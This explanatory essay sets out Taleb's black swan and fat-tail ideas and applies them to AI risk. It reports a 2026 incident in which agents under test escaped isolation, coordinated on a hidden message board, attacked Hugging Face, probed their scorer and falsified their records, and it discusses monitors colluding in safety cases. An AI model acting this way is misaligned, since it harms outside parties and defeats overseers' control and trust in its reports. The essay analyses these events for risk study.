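# Taleb's black swan theory and unforeseeable risks from AI

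## What Taleb means by a black swan and where he says statistics fails

A black swan is an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems predictable afterwards. This sense of the term comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who became a professor of risk engineering at New York University's Polytechnic Institute and has written several books on probability. His 2007 book *The Black Swan* sold more than three million copies and made the phrase common in finance. Writers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence have drawn on it since 2008. The theory explains surprise in terms of what people know, and extreme events in terms of the statistics of certain domains.

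### Surprise depends on the observer

Before Europeans reached Australia, they believed that all swans were white. Every swan they had seen confirmed this, but a single black one was enough to refute it. Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, applies the example to events with three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to their possibility, they have an extreme impact, and people afterwards make up explanations that make them seem predictable. His examples include the First World War, the rise of Hitler, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, the market crash of 1987 and the spread of the Internet, so a black swan need not be a disaster.

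Whether an event is a black swan depends on what the observer expected. In a footnote added to a later edition of the prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb wrote that the most severe misreading of his idea is to look for an "objective" black swan that would be the same for every observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them.

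His best-known illustration is a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days. Each day adds to the bird's evidence that humans care about its welfare, and on day 1,001 it is slaughtered. Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, used the story to criticize bankers who judged loans safe because they had been safe for thirty years. The turkey is most confident just before the slaughter, and more data of the same kind would only have made it more so. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that the slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher. Russell (1912) gave an earlier version in *The Problems of Philosophy*, where a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck.

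Taken strictly, the definition rules out any list of coming black swans. The bank Société Générale used to publish a quarterly chart of "black swan" risks, and Udland (2014), in *Nassim Taleb*, objected that nobody can acknowledge an event's possibility and still call it a black swan. In the draft paper *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) similarly denied that the banking collapse that began in 2007 was a black swan for anyone who had looked closely at the banks' methods. He uses the term "grey swan" for a rare, damaging event that remains consistent with a known statistical pattern, though whether an event is grey or black again depends on the observer.

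This makes the concept hard to test, because nobody can count black swans or estimate their rate without first deciding whose expectations to use. Taleb accepts that, and says an objective probability model of black swans would defeat the purpose.

### Mediocristan and Extremistan

The harm a surprise can do depends on the domain. Taleb sorts domains into two imaginary countries. In Mediocristan, no single observation can change the total much. Adding the heaviest person on the planet to a sample of 1,000 people barely changes their combined weight. In Extremistan, one observation can dominate the total. Taleb wrote in 2008 that adding Bill Gates to the same sample increases its wealth more than 100,000-fold.

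If the heights of two people picked at random add up to 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If their wealth adds up to $36 million, the most likely split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000. Heights follow the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in which the chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the average is 0.00135. The chance of doing that twice in a row is about 1.8 in a million, while the chance of landing more than six standard deviations above the average in one draw is about one in a billion. A very bad total in Mediocristan therefore takes several bad draws, whereas a single draw can produce one in Extremistan.

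Mathematicians have an exact version of this idea. In subexponential distributions, when a sum is very large, the cause is almost always its largest single term. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), a paper Taleb wrote with colleagues, uses this property as the boundary between Mediocristan and Extremistan.

Distributions with this property have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate averages or total harm. Taleb insists that black swans come from incomplete knowledge and that fat tails make their consequences worse, so it is a common mistake to treat a black swan as simply a draw from a fat tail. It is also a common mistake to think that fat tails mean frequent upheaval. When Taleb fattens a Gaussian to resemble financial markets, the share of observations within one standard deviation of the average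 rises from 68 percent to somewhere between 75 and 95 percent. Most days in Extremistan are therefore quieter than a Gaussian would suggest, which makes it hard to recognise from experience.

### The fourth quadrant

Taleb's 2008 essay crosses these two kinds of randomness with two kinds of decision, which gives four cells. Some decisions depend only on whether something happens, while others also depend on the size of the outcome.

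| | Only whether it happens matters | Its size matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediocristan** | First quadrant: a bet on who wins a football match. Statistics works very well. | Third quadrant: pricing pensions from how long people live. Statistics works well. |
| **Extremistan** | Second quadrant: a contract paying a fixed sum if a share price passes a set level. Errors about the tail do little harm. | Fourth quadrant: a bank's market bets with borrowed money, or planning for an epidemic. Statistics fails. |

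(The draft paper swaps the numbers of the second and third quadrants. The fourth is the same in both.)

An example from Taleb shows how a single large movement can matter more than the average. A trader holds a contract that pays 1 − x² each day, where x is that day's market movement in standard deviations. In one week the movements are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the trader gains 2 units. In another they are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, and the trader loses 18 units. The average movement is 0.71 in both weeks, so a trader could predict it perfectly each time and still take the large loss in the second week.

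Taleb assumes by default that a domain whose structure nobody knows belongs to Extremistan. In *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, he told the podcaster Joseph Walker that an outlier can always invalidate a thin-tailed model, whereas a fat-tailed model is compatible with both quiet and violent periods. He would therefore keep the fat-tailed assumption unless there is a solid reason to drop it, such as a physical limit. Human biology rules out a person 500 kilometres tall, but nothing comparable limits a price, or a contagion in which each case causes more cases.

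The asymmetry is strong. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, two partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations from the average. The chance of such an event is about 1 in 10²³ under a Gaussian, but 1 in 203 under one fat-tailed alternative. Taleb applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to these two figures. He finds that someone who began 99.9999 percent sure that the Gaussian was right should afterwards give it a chance of about two in a quadrillion (10¹⁵).

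But Taleb goes too far in telling Walker that nothing can surprise the holder of a fat-tailed model. If ten-sigma events have a chance of 1 in 203 per observation, then 2,000 independent observations without one have a chance of about 1 in 20,000, which should count heavily against the model. A long record without extreme events can therefore refute any particular fat-tailed model, but not fat tails in general, because another fat-tailed model could make such events rarer still. Assuming fat tails by default is best read as a policy for acting in ignorance, not as evidence that a given domain has them. Taleb introduced it that way in 2008, as something he does for the sake of decision making.

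### Rare events need more data than anyone has

The first of two technical arguments for the claim that statistics fails in the fourth quadrant concerns frequency. If an event happens once every 1,000 days on average, Taleb estimates that an observer needs perhaps 3,000 days of data to establish this. If it happens once every 5,000 days, he estimates that the observer needs 15,000 days or more. The amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the event's probability.

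Even those figures are optimistic, because in 3,000 days the observer expects three events, give or take 1.7, and has a 5 percent chance of seeing none. After only 1,000 days, the chance of having seen none is 37 percent. If the rarest events also do the most damage, the observer knows least about the most damaging events.

The record is biased as well as short. Failed banks no longer report returns, so the histories of surviving banks make banking look safer than it is. Many different distributions can also fit the same past data but give different probabilities for events outside it, so the observer has to rely on theory, and more heavily for rarer events. Taleb thinks theories are fragile, especially those of economists. This is the weakest step in his argument, because it depends on how good the theory is. An engineer who understands why a bridge stands, for example, can judge its safety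 without a long record of collapses.

### Small errors in the tail exponent

Fitting a curve to moderately large events and extending it is an unreliable way round the shortage, because an error in the fit grows as the curve is extended. The usual curve is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a large value x is proportional to x^(−α). The number α (alpha) is the tail exponent, and a lower alpha means a fatter tail. In the simplest case, the chance is exactly x^(−α) for every x above 1. The chance of exceeding 10 is then 1 in 100 if alpha is 2 and 1 in 1,000 if alpha is 3. The chance of exceeding 1,000 is one in a million if alpha is 2 and one in a billion if alpha is 3. An error of one in alpha therefore makes the estimate wrong by a factor of ten at 10 and a factor of a thousand at 1,000.

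Taleb computed alpha more than 40,000 times from different samples of economic variables and found a mean absolute error above 1. A change in alpha smaller than that error multiplied the expected loss beyond a given threshold by more than ten.

Taleb is more hopeful in his later book. He recommends estimating alpha first and then deriving the average from it, because this works much better than averaging the observations directly, and he says that the error in alpha can be low. The two positions are compatible because the error depends on how many observations come from the tail. For a pure power law, the standard error of alpha is roughly alpha divided by the square root of that number. If alpha is 3, the error is 1 with nine tail observations and 0.1 with 900. An error of 0.1 puts the probability at x = 1,000 off by a factor of only about two. Estimates of alpha are therefore least reliable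 in domains that have produced only a handful of extreme events, and domains that have produced none provide no data to fit.

### No typical disaster

A power law also has no typical extreme event. Cut it off below some threshold k and what remains is another power law with the same alpha, starting at k. Its average is

k × α / (α − 1),

provided that alpha is greater than 1. At alpha 2 the average value above k is therefore 2k, whatever k is. Losses above $1 million average $2 million, and losses above $1 billion average $2 billion. At alpha 1.1 the average is eleven times the threshold. At 1 or below there is no finite average at all, and Taleb told Walker that deaths in pandemics have an exponent of about one half, though the size of the human population obviously puts a ceiling on them.

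For a Gaussian variable, by contrast, values above three standard deviations average about 3.3, and values above six average about 6.2, so values past a high threshold tend to stay close to it. Human lifespans show a similar pattern. A newborn girl in a rich country can expect to live about 79 years, a woman of 79 about ten more, and a woman of 90 fewer than five more.

Taleb checked the pattern on 43 economic variables, measuring daily moves in units of their average size. Moves larger than 3 units averaged 4.2, those larger than 10 averaged 13.9, and those larger than 20 averaged 35.9. Under a Gaussian distribution, the ratio of the average to the threshold would fall towards one as the threshold rose. Here it is about 1.4 at the first two thresholds and 1.8 at the third, although the last figure is based on only six observations. A person can therefore foresee a war or a credit crisis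 and still have no idea how bad it will be. Morgan Stanley predicted a credit crisis and still nearly failed in it. This is also why Taleb is hostile to prediction markets and to yes-or-no forecasts generally.

### What is proved and what is asserted

Nobody disputes the formulas above, which follow mathematically from assuming a power law with a given alpha. But the evidence that wars, pandemics and share prices actually fit such a law is uneven.

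Markets provide good evidence of fat tails. In 56 years of data on the S&P 500 share index, a single day accounts for 79 percent of the fourth moment, a measure that weights large moves very heavily. For silver, the figure is 94 percent over 46 years. A Gaussian distribution would give less than 1 percent. Taleb treats the power law as a tool for people who don't know the true process, and does not claim that markets follow it exactly.

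The sweeping historical claims in *The Black Swan* have much less support. Taleb writes in the prologue that a few black swans explain almost everything in the world, that their effect has been growing since the last ice age, and that almost no technology of note came from planning. He offers examples, but in the same prologue he dismisses strings of examples chosen to fit a story as "naïve empiricism", and it is difficult to see why his own are any better. A reader can accept everything he says about tails without accepting these claims.

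### Taleb's rules for the fourth quadrant

Since the probabilities of black swans cannot be estimated, Taleb advises changing one's exposure to them. His 2008 essay ends with nine rules, most of them warnings about what to avoid.

The first recommendation is to keep redundancy. Spare capital looks wasteful until a model turns out to be wrong. Taleb compares it to an option, which costs money every year but may one day be necessary for survival. Animals have redundancy in the form of a second kidney, but banks before 2008 kept as little slack as they could. On one day in August 2007, Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its average daily volume of transactions, and Taleb asks whether 29 times would have brought down the system.

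He also says to avoid predicting remote payoffs, though he accepts predicting ordinary ones. In the first three quadrants, he says people should use the best model they can find. In the fourth, he prefers no model to just any model, because people take more risk once they have a number, even one they know is unreliable.

The essay also recommends limiting exposure as a way out of the fourth quadrant. This advice appears next to the map of the four quadrants, before the nine rules and separate from them, and Taleb makes it the main proposal of his draft paper. If a contract caps the loss, everything beyond the cap stops mattering, however fat the tail. The trader who lost 18 units in a week would have gained 1 if the contract had limited any one day's loss to 5, without needing a better forecast. Taleb's version for investors is the "barbell", which puts most of the money in something very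 safe, such as Treasury bills, and a small part in highly speculative bets. The worst case is losing the small part, while the possible gains remain uncapped.

When someone buys protection that caps their losses, the seller takes on the risk of losses beyond the cap. Insurers limit what they pay on each claim, but Taleb concedes that many capped claims together can produce a loss almost indistinguishable from an uncapped one.

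## The view that AI catastrophe could be a black swan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of research into the dangers of advanced AI, brought Taleb's idea into the study of human extinction in 2008. His chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, is about threats to humanity in general, and its section on black swans does not mention AI. The section cites works that Taleb wrote in 2001 and 2005, before *The Black Swan* came out. Yudkowsky claims that people prepare badly for any catastrophe outside their experience. Following Taleb, he blames this mostly on availability bias and hindsight bias.

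People who rely on availability judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. Nobody can recall a human extinction, so Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the chance of one. Similarly, research found that people living on flood plains tended to treat the floods they remembered as the worst that could happen. When dams stopped the small floods, people took fewer precautions, and average yearly damage went up.

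Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once its outcome is known. In a 1975 experiment, Fischhoff and Beyth gave students an account of an obscure 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. They told each of four groups that a different outcome had occurred, and each group rated its own outcome as substantially more likely than the other students did. Yudkowsky argues that people who mistakenly think the past was predictable go on to expect a predictable future.

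He illustrates the danger with a financial instrument that earns $10 with 98 percent probability and loses $1,000 with 2 percent probability. It loses an average of $10.20 per period (0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000). Yet an investor has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of going 50 periods without a loss and ending up $500 ahead. The investor could also learn little about the odds from that record. If the chance of the big loss were just under 1 percent, the instrument would break even, and the chance of 50 periods without a loss would be 61 percent, less than twice as high.

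This instrument is a grey swan by Taleb's strict definition, because the investor can know the odds. Taleb insists on separating grey swans from black swans, but Yudkowsky blurs the distinction by introducing black swans as an especially difficult version of the fat-tail problem. The arithmetic explains why a losing bet can look safe for years, whether or not anybody knows the odds.

Before its collapse, Long-Term Capital Management had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own capital, or about $26 for every dollar of equity. A fall of less than 4 percent in the value of its holdings could therefore wipe it out. Yudkowsky objects that borrowing on this scale almost guaranteed that any black swan would destroy the fund, which people could have recognized without foreseeing Russia's default.

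Yudkowsky uses the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an example of learning too narrow a lesson. The US aviation authority banned box-cutters from aircraft, and officials learned not to let hijacked planes fly over cities. Angry victims blamed the intelligence agencies for missing warnings about al-Qaeda, although these had arrived among a thousand others. Yudkowsky thinks people should have learned to prepare for the unanticipated. He makes a related point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal stiffened in the cold. Engineers had seen signs of trouble with the seals, but preventing the disaster without hindsight would have meant dealing with every warning that looked equally serious.

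### General defences and a specific danger

Yudkowsky's next section makes the advice to prepare for the unanticipated more concrete. Extinction in the coming century is a disjunction, meaning it happens if any one of many routes leads to it, including routes nobody has foreseen. People tend to underestimate the probability of disjunctions. If seven independent events each have a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 52 percent.

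People also pay too much for protection against specific scenarios. In one study, business students about to travel to Bangkok would pay $17.19 on average for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip. Yudkowsky therefore prefers defences that work against many threats. He would rather have engineers build a defence against nanotechnological attack from any source than have diplomats try to prevent such an attack by one country. He values strategies such as colonizing space even more, because they make humanity harder to extinguish by any route.

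The argument supports broad defences, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is. Seven routes to extinction with a 0.1 percent chance each add up to only 0.7 percent, and nobody knows what probability to assign to routes that nobody has thought of. A defence that looks general may also have gaps. A colony on Mars could outlast a pandemic on Earth, but it might not survive a hostile AI that could also reach Mars.

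Yudkowsky's companion chapter in the same book, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk," instead describes a particular danger, an AI that rapidly improves its own abilities while pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Such a disaster would not be a black swan to anyone who had taken the chapter seriously, though its date and details might still be a surprise. The two chapters are compatible, because one of several possible routes to catastrophe can be much more dangerous than the rest. But the AI chapter bases its case for worry on what Yudkowsky thinks people can foresee, and relies little on black swans.

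### Black swans as an engineering problem

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues turned the idea into a design requirement for machine-learning systems, which they said should withstand rare, high-impact events outside prior experience. One of their examples was the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Another was a self-driving car that should ignore a stop sign printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer.

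The two examples belong to different categories in Taleb's theory. One car that misreads a stop sign causes at most one crash, which barely changes the yearly total, whereas the flash crash was a chain reaction of the kind that produces Extremistan losses. Misread stop signs could also cause Extremistan losses if a million cars ran the same flawed software.

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed harder tests with simulated shocks and feedback loops, along with systems that keep adapting after training. They wanted machines to handle such shocks better than people, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 had overwhelmed whole societies. Harder tests would surely help, but a person has to think of each kind of test, or at least design the simulator that generates it, so the tests mostly cover events that would surprise the machine but not its designers.

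*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses "black swan" for a rare input that makes an AI system misbehave catastrophically. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Testing can miss these rare inputs because users supply far more inputs than testers can. Suppose one input in ten million triggers the failure. A million test inputs would miss it about 90 percent of the time, but a billion inputs from users would trigger it about 100 times. The problem is too few test inputs, and it arises even if everybody knows that such failures are possible.

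They propose fault tolerance. A brake cable may snap too rarely for tests to reveal it, but some cable will snap once the manufacturer has sold enough cars, so designers give each wheel its own brake. Developers could likewise apply Taleb's advice about redundancy to software. Other AI models could watch an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), so that several models would have to fail together before anything terrible happened.

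Redundancy helps only to the extent that the parts fail independently. If an agent and two watchdog models each fail once in 1,000 cases, and do so independently, all three fail together once in a billion. If just 1 percent of the agent's failures also disable both watchdogs, all three fail together once in 100,000 cases, which is 10,000 times as often. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to list the possible causes of joint failure and show that each is unlikely. Their own list, which they call illustrative and probably incomplete, includes similar training data, a trick that fools every watchdog, and models that behave well until they see a chance to defect together. A cause missing from the list would be a black swan in something close to Taleb's sense, and the safety case would contain no warning of it.

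The most ambitious proposal borrows another of Taleb's words. He calls something "antifragile" if shocks make it better, as opposed to merely leaving it undamaged. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, want AI safety to adopt this as its aim, with controlled exposure to rare events continuing after a system goes into use. By "black swans" they mean catastrophic events that fall outside a system's current model, so that it gives them almost no probability or underrates their cost. They measure the problem as a gap:

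gap = V(best plan) − V(plan that looks best to the system),

where V is the value a plan would really achieve. A large gap means that the system may follow its plan in good faith and run into disaster.

Jin and Lee's mathematics does not establish their claim that black swans are inevitable in complex systems. They prove that for any world with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a distorted model whose best plan is catastrophically bad in reality. This shows that the failure is possible, but not that any actual system has such a model. A second result gives a lower bound on the gap between the model and reality, but it assumes that the system badly misjudges the plan it has chosen.

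An earlier paper, *Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024), defines the proposed remedy, antifragility, in terms of "regret", the amount by which a system's choices fall short of the best choices available at each moment. A system counts as antifragile if its regret grows less than proportionally as its surroundings become more volatile. A system whose regret doubles when volatility quadruples would qualify, even though volatility still harms it. This is a weaker property than Taleb's, which requires that a thing gain from disorder. Jin also concedes that known theorems seem to rule out even the weaker property when changes are unpredictable enough. He hopes that real environments have structure a system can exploit, but warns that assuming too much structure could exclude the surprises the system is supposed to handle.

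Jin and Lee propose simulated or small-scale shocks from which a system can recover, not reckless experiments. A system can learn a great deal from small shocks when large ones resemble them, but otherwise it may be as unprepared as the residents behind the dam.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests and had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic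 scorer worked. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to read the enormous record.

The incident is a useful test of the black swan idea because so many people said, before or after it, what they had expected. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told Axios that it was possibly the first of its kind (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). On social media, he called it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had acted autonomously, according to KQED.

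Others presented the incident as less surprising. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) pointed out that safety researchers had been giving warnings for years. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the attack was in some sense nothing new, because AI systems had long cheated on tests and had recently become as good at hacking as the best humans. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* treats such incidents as something to expect as technological infrastructure grows more complicated.

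All of these comments came after the event and could reflect hindsight bias, so earlier statements are better evidence. More than three months before the break-in, Fortune (2026) published a warning that an AI agent could do anything a person could do on a computer, and noted that a Microsoft chatbot had threatened to hack a professor in 2023. Clymer and colleagues had written in 2024 that an agent and its watchdogs might coordinate to let misbehaviour through. These sources had therefore described the general kind of event, but none had predicted that hundreds of agents from separate tests would join forces against an outside company.

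Even Ajeya Cotra, a specialist in AI risk who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, misjudged the form it took. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she listed five things she had been very wrong about when she began investigating, a week before OpenAI revealed many of the details. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks for the sake of the group, or to put so much effort into falsifying their own records. The incident was "far more severe" than she had expected.

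For Cotra and others who studied such risks, this was a grey swan, because they knew the kind of event but not its timing or size. For some people inside OpenAI, it was probably closer to a black swan. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal team had in late May noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp what this meant.

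The break-in does not fit the second part of Taleb's definition well, because the direct damage was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and OpenAI said its own customers' data and services were unaffected. The indirect effects were larger. OpenAI delayed some training of its most advanced models, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, called it the most consequential hack since a student's runaway program infected a tenth of the internet's machines in 1988. Still, everyone involved can recover from the break-in, so it is at most a much milder version of the catastrophes Yudkowsky was writing about.

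### Foreseeable, but by whom?

The third part of the definition, an explanation after the fact that makes the event seem predictable, came in November. California Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* because, he said, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleged that the company had ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped.

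Yudkowsky's chapter describes a 1995 experiment on hindsight bias, in which Kamin and Rachlinski asked people about a city that had decided not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge. They told participants that the city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood exceeded 10 percent. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76 percent thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57 percent found the city negligent. An explicit warning against hindsight bias made no real difference, as 56 percent of those who received it still found the city negligent.

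Knowing the outcome more than doubled the share of people who thought the city should have acted, from 24 percent to 57 percent. Anyone judging OpenAI now, including Bonta and any judge, also knows the outcome. This is a good reason to distrust an unsupported claim that a harm was foreseeable, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, because hindsight bias also affects judgements about hazards that really were foreseeable.

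California has evidence that was not available to the people in the drawbridge experiment. OpenAI's staff had seen agents get around restrictions before the attack, and the company had chosen to run the tests with weaker safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI had also been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. These facts predate the outcome, but hindsight can still influence which of them people pick out. As with *Challenger*, a fair judge would want to know how many other warnings looked just as serious in May and June, and what acting on all of them would have required.

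The suit also alleges, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control over agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. If the company knew of many such cases before July, the attack looks much more foreseeable. If it found most of them while searching its records afterwards, the total is weak evidence of what it could have expected. California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions. A court can assess that claim by comparing the company's statements with its practices, without estimating the chance of an attack.

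OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. After describing the problem as one the industry already knew about, OpenAI cannot easily argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, even if it was the first of its kind.

The weeks before the break-in also include a small example of the narrow learning that Yudkowsky criticized. After the agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team closed a route the agents had used and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the agents' message board. The company resumed the tests, and by July 8 the agents had set up another board. In August, OpenAI announced better isolation and tighter limits on internet access, which address much the same kind of escape. It also promised more monitoring and said it would slow the growth of capabilities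 when necessary to keep safeguards ahead of the risks. These two measures could help against quite different failures.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which assumes that later failures will also be visible in time. Cotra is not so sure, because these agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. She thinks future groups of agents could hide their actions better.

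## The dispute over whether unpredictability justifies precaution about AI

If AI systems might hide their failures until it is too late, waiting for proof of harm is a poor way to decide what to allow. Taleb published a rule for such dangers in 2014 with the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam of the New England Complex Systems Institute. They had genetically modified crops in mind. Other writers have applied similar rules to AI, but Taleb has declined to.

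### Ruin and the burden of proof

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* proposes a rule for actions that might lead to ruin, a loss from which a system can never recover. A gambler is ruined when he has no money left to bet, and a species is ruined when it goes extinct. Taleb and his co-authors argue that whoever proposes such an action must show with near-certainty that it is safe, and that opponents don't have to show that it is dangerous.

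Taleb and his co-authors call their precautionary principle "non-naive" because they want people to use it rarely. The harm must be irreversible and systemic, meaning that it can spread through the whole system. For local dangers, however serious, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They redraw Taleb's four quadrants so that the fourth contains systemic exposures with fat tails, and they apply the principle only to that quadrant.

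Nuclear power mostly falls outside it. Specialists have studied reactor accidents at length, and the damage stays far smaller than global. Taleb told Walker that a small reactor exploding in California would not affect one in Bogotá. The authors would think again if the world used nuclear power in very large quantities. (Taleb discloses in the paper that an American association of nuclear operators paid him to lecture in 2011.)

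Taleb and his co-authors think precaution should apply to genetically modified crops partly because the crops breed with wild plants and can't be separated from them afterward. Farmers also grow these crops over enormous areas. In 2014 they made up almost 90 percent of American corn and 94 percent of American soybeans, so a hidden defect could reach nearly everyone. Taleb and his co-authors don't think they need to say what the defect would be, because in their view an analyst can tell how far harm might spread by studying how a system is connected.

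David Ropeik, a writer on risk, complained in Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs* that the case that modified crops could cause ruin rests largely on speculation, and that none of the studies cited for it predicts anything like ruin. Taleb and his co-authors say that biologists who doubt them commit the "carpenter fallacy". They argue that a probabilist who studies roulette doesn't need to be a carpenter, because knowing how to build the wheel doesn't help with the odds of a long series of bets. Gelman (2015), a statistician generally sympathetic to Taleb, liked this reply. But a probabilist can work out those odds only after someone has counted the slots on the wheel, and whether modified crops can cause ruin at all is a question about biology.

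The burden of proof may also be impossible to meet. The authors hold that controlled experiments cannot reveal every systemic consequence of an action in a complex world. If so, no amount of testing would satisfy them, and the principle would come close to banning whatever it covers.

### A one-in-10,000 risk, taken 10,000 times

The authors' main reason for treating ruin differently is that small risks add up. Suppose an action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin. Taking it once looks reasonable, and by the same reasoning so does taking it again. The chance of ruin after n exposures is

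1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ,

which is about 1 percent after 100 exposures and 63 percent after 10,000. It approaches certainty as n grows. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

That conclusion depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If each risk is half the one before, the total is

1/10,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2/10,000,

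and humanity can go on taking such risks forever with about a 99.98 percent chance of surviving them all. Ruin is certain in the long run only if the sum of the risks grows without limit. Even then the long run can be very long. If the risks shrink as 1/10,000, 1/20,000, 1/30,000 and so on, their sum has no limit, but the chance of ruin after 10,000 exposures is still only about 0.1 percent.

Taleb argues that people who defend a single small risk should judge the whole activity it belongs to. He told Walker that one cigarette might seem worth the risk for the pleasure, but asked whether anyone smokes only once. This is a good reason to reject a policy of accepting every risk below some fixed threshold, but it doesn't show that every such risk is unacceptable. A society could instead cap the total risk at, for example, 1 in 1,000, which would allow about ten risks of 1 in 10,000, though the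 cap would be hard to enforce.

The NESS (2014), a sceptics' blog, objected instead that harm need not accumulate. A person can fall one foot a hundred times without injury, though a single fall of a hundred feet might be fatal. The blog called it biologically naive to assume that each new modified crop adds to the risk. The objection confuses damage with probability. Someone who survives a round of Russian roulette is unhurt, but each further round adds to the chance of dying. The objection works only if each new crop has no chance of causing ruin, which is what the two sides disagree about.

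### When refusing is also a risk

A second argument does not depend on repetition. Its premise is that ruin has an infinite cost because it is permanent. Multiplying that cost by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected cost, which no finite benefit can offset.

If ruin counts as infinite harm, an action with a 1 in 10 chance of ruin has the same infinite expected harm as one with a 1 in a billion chance, so comparing expected harms gives no reason to prefer the second. Refusing a technology also carries some chance of ruin, because the technology might have prevented a catastrophe. Alan Forrester, following the physicist David Deutsch, makes this point in Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticising Taleb’s Precautionary Principle Paper*. Existing knowledge also contains errors, some of which could be fatal. The Black Death killed between 30 and 60 percent of Europe's population,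 and Forrester wants people to learn to manipulate genes partly to stop such plagues.

An obvious repair is to drop the infinities and choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin, but this requires probability estimates, and the principle is presented as working without them. Suppose humanity faces a 3 in 10,000 chance of extinction from a pandemic, and a new technology would cut this to 1 in 10,000 but add a 1 in 10,000 risk of its own. The repaired rule would favor adopting the technology, because the total risk would fall from 3 to 2 in 10,000.

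They do answer a version of the objection, the claim that the world needs modified crops to prevent famine. They compare this to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty, and say that famine has simpler remedies, such as turning less corn into fuel. They would generally rather remove a source of danger than add a technology to fight it, because the addition may bring dangers of its own. They also think leaving nature alone is very safe, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years.

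The first reply is reasonable where a simpler remedy exists. The appeal to nature's record is weaker, because nobody would be here to observe that record if the Earth had not survived. Taleb himself finds the same bias in the histories of surviving banks. The record also doesn't cover dangers people created recently, such as nuclear weapons.

Precaution does not require assuming infinite harm. The philosopher Huw Price proposes a more modest rule: the more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) was responding to well-qualified commentators who, he thought, had neglected this in discussing AI. His rule lets people treat a 1 in 10 chance of ruin as worse than a 1 in a billion chance, but they still need some idea of which one they face.

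### What Taleb said about AI

Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) argued in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* that the burden of proof should fall on AI companies, which should have to show that their products are safe before releasing them. They considered self-improving AI the most dangerous kind.

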